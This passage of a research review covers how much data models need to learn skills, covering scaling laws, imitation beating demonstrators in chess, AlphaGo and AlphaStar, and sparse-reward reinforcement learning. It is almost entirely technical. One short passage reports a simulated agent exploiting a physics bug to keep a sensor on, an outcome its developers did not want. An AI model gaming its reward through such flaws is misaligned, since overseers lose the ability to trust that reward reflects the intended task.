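| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

These figures are rough because Yao and colleagues tried only a few amounts of data. For example, the model failed on four hops with 1 million questions and succeeded with 2 million, so the threshold lies in between. Each extra hop took about ten times as much data in this set-up and four or five times as much in a smaller one with 10 relations.

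The amount of data needed grows because the number of possible combinations grows. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the model needed no more data than it had for two hops, although it still had to chain four facts. The model got almost every new four-hop question right after training on an eighth of the possible ones, so it wasn't just memorising answers.

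Teaching easier questions first greatly reduced the data needed. A model that learned two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Including the easier questions, it trained on about 232,000, roughly a ninth of 2 million. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a related task in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. When trained only on the hardest examples, a broad class of learning methods, a stand-in for the usual way of training networks, needs either data or computing time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding easier examples makes the growth only polynomial. In their proof, mixing easy and hard examples works as well as presenting them in order. Yao and colleagues found otherwise,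 so the benefit of a fixed order may depend on the task or the training method.

### What written steps change

A model that writes "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" before it answers turns a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes four models, including GPT-4o, that learned invented facts separately through fine-tuning. They answered new two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't.

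A model that writes out each step doesn't have to learn from as many combinations of facts. Yao and colleagues' invented world contains 10,000 facts and 16 million four-hop questions. A model that knows the facts and has learned to look them up one at a time could in principle answer all of the questions, and it could answer longer ones by taking more steps, without learning more facts.

Written steps also help with patterns that depend on many variables. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied parity, a task in which a model is given a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether the sum of the digits in certain secret positions is odd or even. Changing any of those digits changes the answer, so a model that has learned only some of the positions does no better than chance. Wen and colleagues proved that, for models with limited memory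 that are trained on each example only a few times, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of secret positions. When the data includes the running total after each secret digit, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the string.

Even a few examples contain enough information to identify the pattern, so a lack of information doesn't explain the exponential growth. With 20 digits and 6 secret positions, there are 38,760 possible sets of positions. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so a program that checked every set would almost certainly find the right one after 25 examples. Without written steps, Wen and colleagues' models learned this task from 10,000 examples, but many needed hundreds of passes through them, while a model trained with the steps needed only five passes.

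The amount of data needed to learn a pattern therefore depends on the pattern, how the learner works, and what the examples show. This fits the success of distillation from reasoning traces. It also supports the view that builders' skill matters, because someone has to know that the reasoning steps are worth recording.

### Why depth helps

Without structure to exploit, even a moderate number of variables would make learning impossible. If a task depended on 50 variables in an arbitrary way, and a learner needed an example for each combination of high and low values, it would need 2^50 examples, or about a quadrillion. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has an effective dimension of about 50, but networks learn to classify its images from about 10 million examples.

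Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, suggest that networks manage this because real data has a hierarchical structure. A picture of a person contains a face and a body, the face contains eyes and a nose, and the eyes consist of edges. Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial version of this, called the random hierarchy model:

1. Start with a class, such as "person".
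2. Replace it with a group of s features, chosen at random from m groups that all mean the same thing.
3. Replace each of those features with a group of s smaller features, again chosen from m equivalent groups.
4. Repeat until there have been L rounds of replacement.

The network sees only the smallest features and has to work out the class. With n_c classes, deep networks needed about

n_c × m^L

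examples. Two-layer networks, in a simple case, needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs.

Suppose there are 10 classes, 10 equivalent groups for each feature, and 2 features in each group. With three levels, an input has 8 features, and a deep network needs about 10,000 examples out of 100 million possible inputs. With four levels, an input has 16 features, and it needs about 100,000 examples out of 10^16. The extra level multiplies the data needed by 10 and the number of possible inputs by 100 million.

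Depth helps because the network can solve the puzzle one level at a time. Equivalent groups tend to appear with the same classes, so a network with enough data can learn to treat them as the same. It can then replace each group with a single feature, which halves the length of the input in this example, and look for equivalent groups at the next level. The formula gives the amount of data needed to distinguish the link between a small group of features and the class from chance.

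In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that a deep network can learn from roughly m^L examples when it is trained one layer at a time and its design matches the size of the groups. Nobody has yet proved that shallow networks need exponentially more. Real images and sentences are also more ambiguous than this artificial data, so the formula is more useful for explaining why deep networks work than for predicting how much data a real task needs.

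### Predicting data needs from the structure of language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent theory that makes predictions about real text, starting from two measurements. The first is how much easier it becomes to predict the next token given more of the preceding text. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get farther apart.

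The correlation between tokens n places apart falls in proportion to n^−β. With P tokens of training data, sampling noise hides any correlation weaker than about P^−0.5, so a model can learn to use context up to a length proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If the remaining loss falls in proportion to n^−γ, where n is now the usable context length, then it falls in proportion to P^(−γ/(2β)) as the data grows.

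For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, γ is about 0.325 and β about 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with results from training small transformers, even though the theory has no adjustable constants.

A transformer therefore avoids the exponential growth in data that trigram-style models need. In this theory, doubling the length of context it can use takes about 3.4 times as much data on TinyStories and 3.7 times as much on WikiText. Halving the remaining loss takes far more, about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and about 140 times as much on WikiText.

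Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory only on usable contexts of a few dozen tokens, so it may not hold for models that train on trillions of tokens and read whole books. It also doesn't limit every possible learner, since a different type of network has learned simple artificial data faster than the theory would predict.

### How much data a bigger model can save

Larger models learn more from the same data, so Patel asked how much data a developer could save by making a model as large as possible. He used a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a DeepMind model called Chinchilla:

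L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less data. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so at this point the model penalty is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times the data penalty.

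An infinitely large model has no model penalty, so the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its previous size without raising the total loss. Since the data penalty is proportional to D^−0.28, the developer can then use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten.

Patel also considers the suggestion that models would learn as efficiently as people if they were as large as a brain. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. By the same formula, a model 20 times as large would need about 4.5 times less data.

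The exact factor depends on the constants, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding and a fitting procedure that stopped too early had distorted the published values. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses 0.353 for both exponents, which gives a factor of 7.1. The WikiText exponent of 0.141 would give about 140 if it applied to both terms. The starting balance between the model and data penalties matters too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more data than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run. If the model penalty started at twice the data penalty, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 50.

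There are also reasons to doubt the formula itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the predicted runs get larger relative to the runs used to fit it, and an infinitely large model is the extreme case. The formula also assumes that the benefits of model size and data add together. *Skaling* (2026) lets them interact and generally predicts the results of other training runs more accurately. Still, for an infinitely large model to reduce the data needed by a factor of a million, both exponents would have to be about 0.05, far below any of these estimates.

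### Two hundred million words

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The estimate is fairly generous, since it requires about 15 hours of exposure every day. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as many tokens as a person gets words, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as many.

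One objection is that people start with the results of billions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained model. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, with most of the learning taking place during a person's life.

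This is a convincing answer to the claim that people are born with the equivalent of a trained model. But it also means that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of experience to produce a good learning algorithm. AI developers would have to find one too, though they might need less experience to do it.

Patel adds that even if initial training is comparable to evolution, models should learn quickly afterwards, but they don't. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. His argument is less convincing now that Generalist's robot model can often do a simple task after a single demonstration, although a person would probably do better.

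Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting all of this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then have only about 100 times as much data as a person with 100 billion. He responds that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who sign and read take in even fewer than 200 million words.

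This shows that people can do without sight or without hearing, but not that sensory experience contributes little. Blind people still learn from sound, touch and movement, and deaf people still learn from sight.

The comparison also doesn't account for how much more models know. No adult can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history. If skills follow the frequencies in the earlier example, a model learns about 1,400 times as many skills from 50,000 times as much data, so breadth accounts for part of the gap. But breadth doesn't explain why self-driving cars need so much data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel thinks that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Some of that extra data may go towards rare situations that a new driver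 would also handle badly.

None of these objections removes the gap entirely, so I think Patel is right that making current models larger won't close it. But his figures don't show that closing it is impossible, or even especially difficult.

### If learning algorithms improved

Researchers have found ways to get more out of a fixed amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repeated passes through the data, larger models, stronger safeguards against memorisation, and averaging the predictions of several models. With 200 million tokens, about as many words as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, this combination matched a standard method that used 5.17 times as much data. But Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that repeating the same text beyond a certain point does more harm than good,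 and that the computing power is better used on a larger model.

A much larger improvement would change what developers have to collect. Suppose a new algorithm needed a thousandth as many examples of each skill. With the frequencies in the earlier example, a model could learn the same skills from a thousandth of the data or 100 times as many skills from the same data. Skills that are now too rare to learn from ordinary text would become learnable from it, so developers would not have to hire experts to demonstrate them.

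An algorithm that improved the exponent would help even more. In that example, halving the remaining loss takes 8 times as much data, and halving it four times takes 4,096 times as much. If the loss fell in proportion to D^−0.5 instead of D^−0.33, halving it four times would take only 256 times as much.

Davidson's argument therefore relies heavily on his expectation that automated researchers will find more efficient algorithms. If he is right, the quantity of data would no longer be the main constraint for many skills, though Reed's problem of missing data would remain. If developers had only a few examples of a task, it would also matter more which examples they had.

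Patel doesn't think AI companies need human-level efficiency to make money. A person could never finish reading every public program on GitHub, but a model can learn to program that way once and then use the skill in billions of conversations. This works well for tasks that many people need done, but less well for jobs in which people face unfamiliar problems every day, because nobody can collect thousands of examples of a problem that has only just come up.

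## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it imitates

Under the right conditions, a model can outperform everyone it imitates. This can happen when its training data comes from many people, as most training data does, because they make different mistakes and know different things. It can also happen when software picks the likeliest of the model's predictions instead of drawing from all of them in proportion to their probability. Otherwise, the model might only become as good as the people it copies, even with unlimited data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, states that a perfect imitator will match its demonstrator but not surpass them.

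### Why an exact copy can't beat the best demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the title word for an imitator that scores higher than every demonstrator in its training data. In their definition, k experts, f₁ to f_k, answer questions, and each expert gives every possible answer some probability. A reward measures how good each answer is, and R(f) is the average reward earned by answering according to f. A model f̂ that learns from the experts' answers achieves transcendence if

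R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k)).

An exact copy can't do this if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. As in the earlier 70-to-30 example, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the proportions in its data. Its probabilities are therefore the average of the experts' probabilities. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so it averages in the same way:

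R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k))/k.

A model that exactly copies a group of people performs at the group's average, which can't be higher than the best member's performance. If three chess players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that copies each of them a third of the time will find it 60% of the time, less often than the best player.

This proof assumes the imitator has unlimited data and can learn any function, so a bigger model or a larger dataset wouldn't change the result. The proof doesn't apply if software alters the probabilities before choosing an answer, or if some experts answer certain questions more often than others do.

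### Low temperature as a vote

Software usually changes the probabilities through a setting called temperature, written τ. At τ = 1, the software draws answers with the model's own probabilities. At any other temperature, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives one chess move a probability of 60% and four other moves 10% each. At τ = 0.5, the software squares these numbers, and the 60% move gets 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 90%. At τ = 0.25, it gets 99.7%. As τ approaches zero, the software always plays the most likely move.

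The model's probabilities match the share of players who chose each move, so always playing the most likely move means playing the most popular one. If 60% of players choose the best move in a position, the model plays it every time, while a typical player plays it 60% of the time. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, the model makes it every time, even though the other 40% avoid it.

A model that imitates two players and always picks the most common move in their combined play can find the best move even when both players usually miss it. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise falls into a trap, but each falls into a different trap. The average of their choices is 40% for the best move and 30% for each trap, so the model always plays the best move.

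Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence whenever the answer that wins the vote scores higher than the best expert. This can happen even with one demonstrator. If a player usually knows the right move but sometimes plays at random, a model can learn the player's usual moves and leave out the random ones. So the claim in *What Broke & Why* holds for an exact copy of one person, but not for a model that always gives the person's most common answer.

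Voting is less reliable for text because writers can express the same answer in different ways. Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer but split evenly between three opening words, while the other 40% all start a wrong answer with the same word. Choosing the most likely word at each step then leads to the wrong answer. Sampling many complete answers and choosing the most common conclusion can avoid this. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures did improve several language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

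### Chess models that beat their demonstrators

The main experiment in *Transcendence* used about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They had no access to a board, the players' ratings or an explicit statement of the rules. Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at each of three strength levels.

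At a temperature close to zero, the model that learned from players rated up to 1000 and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it learned from, as expected from the proof.

To find where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this estimate by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a small share of positions. This fits how weak players lose. They make reasonable moves for most of the game but blunder at a critical moment.

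The third model did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data wasn't diverse enough. A player rated 1000 can resemble one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 may not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random slips, because the weaker player lacks some of the stronger one's knowledge. In positions that came up often, players' choices did vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits.

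That explanation is plausible, but three models aren't enough to establish it. None of them got much past 1500, so a small network that plays without seeing the board may have reached its own limit.

An earlier project called Maia gives some independent support for the voting effect. Its developers trained nine models on human games, each aimed at a different rating level between 1100 and 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each model plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing against the 1100 model to playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that model's rating in blitz, a fast form of chess, as 1487. If the models trained on stronger players also outperform those players, 1500 isn't a general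 barrier, but the Maia team's post gives no ratings to confirm this.

Choosing the most common human move still reproduces many human mistakes. When a chess player made a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen, Maia predicted that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. In those positions, a model that always played the move it rated most likely would have made the same blunder.

A larger, more recent model gained little from better demonstrators. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a 210-million-parameter model on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. When it always played its most probable legal move, it reached 1837 on a Stockfish-based scale. Further training on 26 million games by players rated at least 2200 raised this to 1890. The Stockfish scale doesn't match Lichess ratings, so we can't tell from these results whether the model outperformed the players it imitated.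 But raising the demonstrators' minimum rating by 400 points improved the model by only 53, which suggests that its ability to copy strong players was also a limit. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, while the model has to choose each move without searching.

### How much a vote can gain

Removing scattered errors can greatly improve performance on long tasks. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions and each demonstrator gets each decision right 90% of the time. A demonstrator completes the whole task without a mistake about 12% of the time. If their errors are scattered, a model that makes the demonstrators' most common choice at every step uses no knowledge beyond theirs but never makes a mistake.

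But a vote can only select what demonstrators already do often. If 5% of players find a strong sacrifice and 60% play the obvious move, a model at low temperature will almost never play the sacrifice. Voting therefore works best against careless errors and worst where only a few experts know what to do. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

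A student can sometimes correct its teacher's non-random errors if the student's training stops early. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed a small teacher network that learns from correct answers and a much wider student network that learns only from the teacher's predictions. Under the right conditions, the student learns the main pattern first and the teacher's mistakes later, so its error falls below the teacher's and then rises as training continues. If training never stops, the student's error ends up equal to the teacher's.

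Oliveira and Paquette scaled the errors so that a network that has learned nothing scores 1. They derived that the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's. Students of better teachers can therefore improve more in relative terms. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could be as low as 0.01, a tenth of the teacher's, but if the teacher's error is 0.5, the student's could be no lower than 0.25, or half.

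For simple patterns, the best stopping time brings the student's error close to this limit. When the data mixes simple and complicated patterns, different parts of the answer can require different stopping times, and the gain may be smaller. The theory describes an idealised two-layer network, so the square law may not hold for language models. The best stopping time also depends on the true pattern, which the student doesn't have.

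### Learning from specialists

An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators without a lower temperature if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If each wrote half the text in each field, an exact imitator would also score 60%. But if each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both fields.

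Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. For two experts, a and b, they proved that an exact copy can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

Here r_a and r_b are the experts' rewards on a question, g_a and g_b are their shares of the training text on that question, and E is the average over all test questions. The expert who is better at a question must tend to write more about it than the other expert does.

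They contrast selection with skill denoising, in which a vote removes scattered errors, and skill generalization, in which a model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. To test all three, they used a network of roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 people, places and other things, all fictional so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, wrote the paragraphs that a language model learned from.

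To test denoising, Abreu and colleagues gave each of 100 experts a random 20% of the facts. A GPT-2 model trained on these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On a typical fact, about 20 experts were right and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common one. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

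The simulation drew every expert's errors independently, which favors the model. Real people copy each other's errors, read the same misleading sources and find the same wrong answers tempting, and adding more people who share a misconception doesn't help correct it.

Selection can work even when non-experts share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew. On the internet, however, people with strong false beliefs about medicine may write about it more than doctors do, in which case selection would favour the wrong source.

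Selection alone lets a model match but not surpass the best person on each question, which is the hardest of Cunningham's benchmarks. The model can still be much more widely capable than any individual. Physical Intelligence labels the quality of robot recordings for a similar purpose.

### Answers that no demonstrator knew

Skill generalization requires a model to combine knowledge from different sources, not just choose the right one. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won, but nobody knows both facts. A model that learned from both experts can say which award the film's writer won if it can connect the two facts.

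Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. They then asked it two-step questions that no expert could answer. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for always giving the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised it to more than 60%.

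Once the model has written down the intermediate answer, the fact it still needs is one that some expert knew, so generalization becomes selection.

Newer work confirms that models struggle to make these connections without written steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on public text answered at least 99% of simple questions about birth years correctly, but most were near chance on a two-step version. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the test included 500 tokens of background text.

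The training objective may be part of the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested two-step questions in which the person or thing linking the two facts never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They then designed models that look up the link first and feed it back in as if it were a word. Two of their three designs answered almost all of these questions after training to predict only the answers. When such a model had to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it still recalled both facts.

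With written steps, generalization can in principle take a model much further than the other two routes. The model could reach anything that follows from its sources' combined knowledge, and in mathematics every theorem follows from axioms that a student can learn. But the right steps are hard to find. If each step of a ten-step proof could go in 20 directions, there would be about 10 trillion possible sequences. Imitation makes familiar steps more likely, which narrows the search when a new proof resembles old ones but may mislead the model when it doesn't.

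Abreu and colleagues state that their framework doesn't capture skill discovery. They don't define the term, but it presumably means gaining an ability that the demonstrators lack and that doesn't come from correcting, selecting or combining what they know, such as finding the laws of planetary motion in Brahe's journal. Their experiments therefore support the claim that an imitator can beat each of its demonstrators, but leave open whether it could do something they couldn't have done by pooling their knowledge.

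### Copying a source that is already superhuman

A model can also surpass people by imitating something that isn't a person. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) by training a model to imitate the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish reached its strength by searching through possible continuations, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating on a list of chess programs as 3652.

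Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games but ignored the moves the players chose. Instead, they had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move and estimate the chance of winning after it. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the software runs the model on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking further ahead.

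The model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. In a separate tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per move, 2711. At that difference, Stockfish should score about 91% against the model. Ruoss and colleagues expected this, writing that their method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the program that supplied the estimates.

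In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think that calling such models grandmasters goes beyond the evidence. Lichess ratings run well above in-person tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these models in long games, where people have more time to think. So the experiment shows that imitation can transfer much of a superhuman program's skill, but not that the imitator is superhuman too.

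They also explain why copying a program that searches is a poor way to learn to play without searching. The program's preferences are only a rough guide to which move is best for a player that can't look ahead. The imitator also gets into positions that rarely arise in the program's own games, which is the problem DAgger addresses for robots. Miłosz and colleagues had a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, practise against itself, and its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%.

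The DeepMind result shows that an imitator can exceed human level when its source does, but it may still be limited to about the level of that source. The source here was Stockfish, whose skill came mainly from search and the programmers who improved it. Most kinds of work have no comparable program to copy.

People can sometimes give better demonstrations with a computer's help. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three robot tasks that skilled operators nearly always failed, such as moving a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any. Operators can usually say what goes wrong, for example that the plate tilts too far, even when they can't prevent it. Song and colleagues had a coding agent write software that limits the operator's commands to avoid such failures, and then revise it after reviewing recordings of the attempts.

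With this software, the operators' success rate rose from 0–10% to 70–90%. Models that learned from the recordings succeeded 60–70% of the time, far more often than unaided operators but less often than assisted ones. The models needed the same software while they worked, so they hadn't learned the whole skill. The operators also did better with the coding agent's limits than with limits that human experts had written.

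## Whether practice with automatic checking adds new ability

A model that imitates people can outperform them by leaving out their mistakes or combining what they know. A model that practises can also try things none of them did and keep what works. Games are the best place to measure what practice adds, because the rules determine who won and researchers have trained similar networks by imitation and by practice.

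### Go with and without human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted people's moves in new positions 57.0% of the time. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.

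After this practice, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The full AlphaGo program looks ahead, using a network to choose which moves to explore. It played better with a network trained only to imitate people than with one that had also practised, although the practised network was stronger on its own. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while practice had concentrated the network on the single best one. Researchers have since found a similar loss of variety in language models.

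AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared its network with one of the same design that learned from human games.

| Training | Professionals' moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days (larger network) | 51.3% | 0.180 |

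(The paper's text says that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, which contradicts its own table.)

The self-play program was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but it beat the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training, so copying people and playing well were clearly different goals in this case. The self-play program also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later tended to play variations that people hadn't known.

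Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. The final program was rated 5,185, while its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

### When practice alone fails

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go. A player takes thousands of actions before finding out who won. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, it was above 99.8% of them.

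AlphaStar also relied on human games during practice. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so practice will teach it to avoid aircraft. It is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct actions that would make aircraft pay off. Vinyals and colleagues therefore penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from the imitator, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. They measured the effect of each use of human data in a smaller experiment:

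| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

The program trained without human data was worse than the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent, rated 418. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator added only 84 points unless human games also guided the practice. These runs were short, so longer practice might have narrowed the gaps, but DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

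*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) found an even sharper contrast on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. In one, the program had to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor and walk through the door that opened. It usually got a reward only at the end. Imitating 100 human demonstrations per task didn't solve any, and neither did billions of steps of reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with the demonstrations solved six, and did better than the average demonstrator on four.

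The program also found a solution that none of the demonstrators had used. They had held a door open by stacking two blocks so that one kept touching a sensor. The program instead pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way that made the sensor stay on by itself. The sensor stayed on because of a bug in the simulation, so practice had taught the program something new that its developers didn't want.

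### Reinforcement learning as a way to make data

Patel describes reinforcement learning in *The data black hole at the center of AI* as a kind of synthetic data generation, because the model writes several answers to each problem and the verifier picks out the ones worth learning from. Many methods weight each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If the model writes G answers, the change to its parameters is roughly proportional to

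(r₁ − r̄)∇log π(y₁) + … + (r_G − r̄)∇log π(y_G).

Here r is 1 for an answer that passed and 0 for one that failed, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇log π(y) is the change that would make answer y more likely. If 4 answers out of 64 pass, r̄ is 1/16, so each correct answer has a weight of 15/16 and each wrong one −1/16. Imitation uses the same expression with a weight of 1 on every demonstration. Reinforcement learning of this kind is therefore close to imitation of the model's own answers that pass the verifier.

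Developers sometimes separate the two steps completely. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) began with a round of reinforcement learning, which produced a model that could reason but wrote far too much. They had it solve each problem several times, kept the shortest correct solution and had the model cut anything redundant. They then trained the original model on these solutions by ordinary imitation and continued with more reinforcement learning.

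If every answer fails, every weight in the formula is zero, which is the problem that Patel thinks expert demonstrations solve. How often it happens depends on the starting model:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% |

With 1,000 problems and a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt, a developer would get at least one correct solution to about 62 of them, which may be enough to start learning. At one in a million, the developer would need to go through all 1,000 problems about 16 times to expect a single success. Demonstrations that raised the chance from one in a million to one in a thousand would produce a thousand times as many correct solutions for the same computing power.

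### Easier problems and partial credit

Developers may be able to get the first successes in other ways. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several on a puzzle that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. The puzzle listed the connections between numbered points, which formed ten paths leading out from a centre, each with ten points. The model had to find the path to a given end point.

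Giving partial credit didn't help. One method scored each step by having the model continue from that step many times and checking whether the chance of success had risen. But none of the continuations succeeded, so no step got any credit. When Prakash and Buvanesh had stronger models write the continuations, at least half of the steps got some credit, but the model being trained still didn't learn. It often ended up repeating the same characters.

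The model did learn to solve the hard puzzles when half of the training puzzles were easier ones with five paths of five points, with no change to the learning method. But the easier puzzles had to teach the right skill. With two paths of five points, the model learned to check two paths and then guess. With five paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching.

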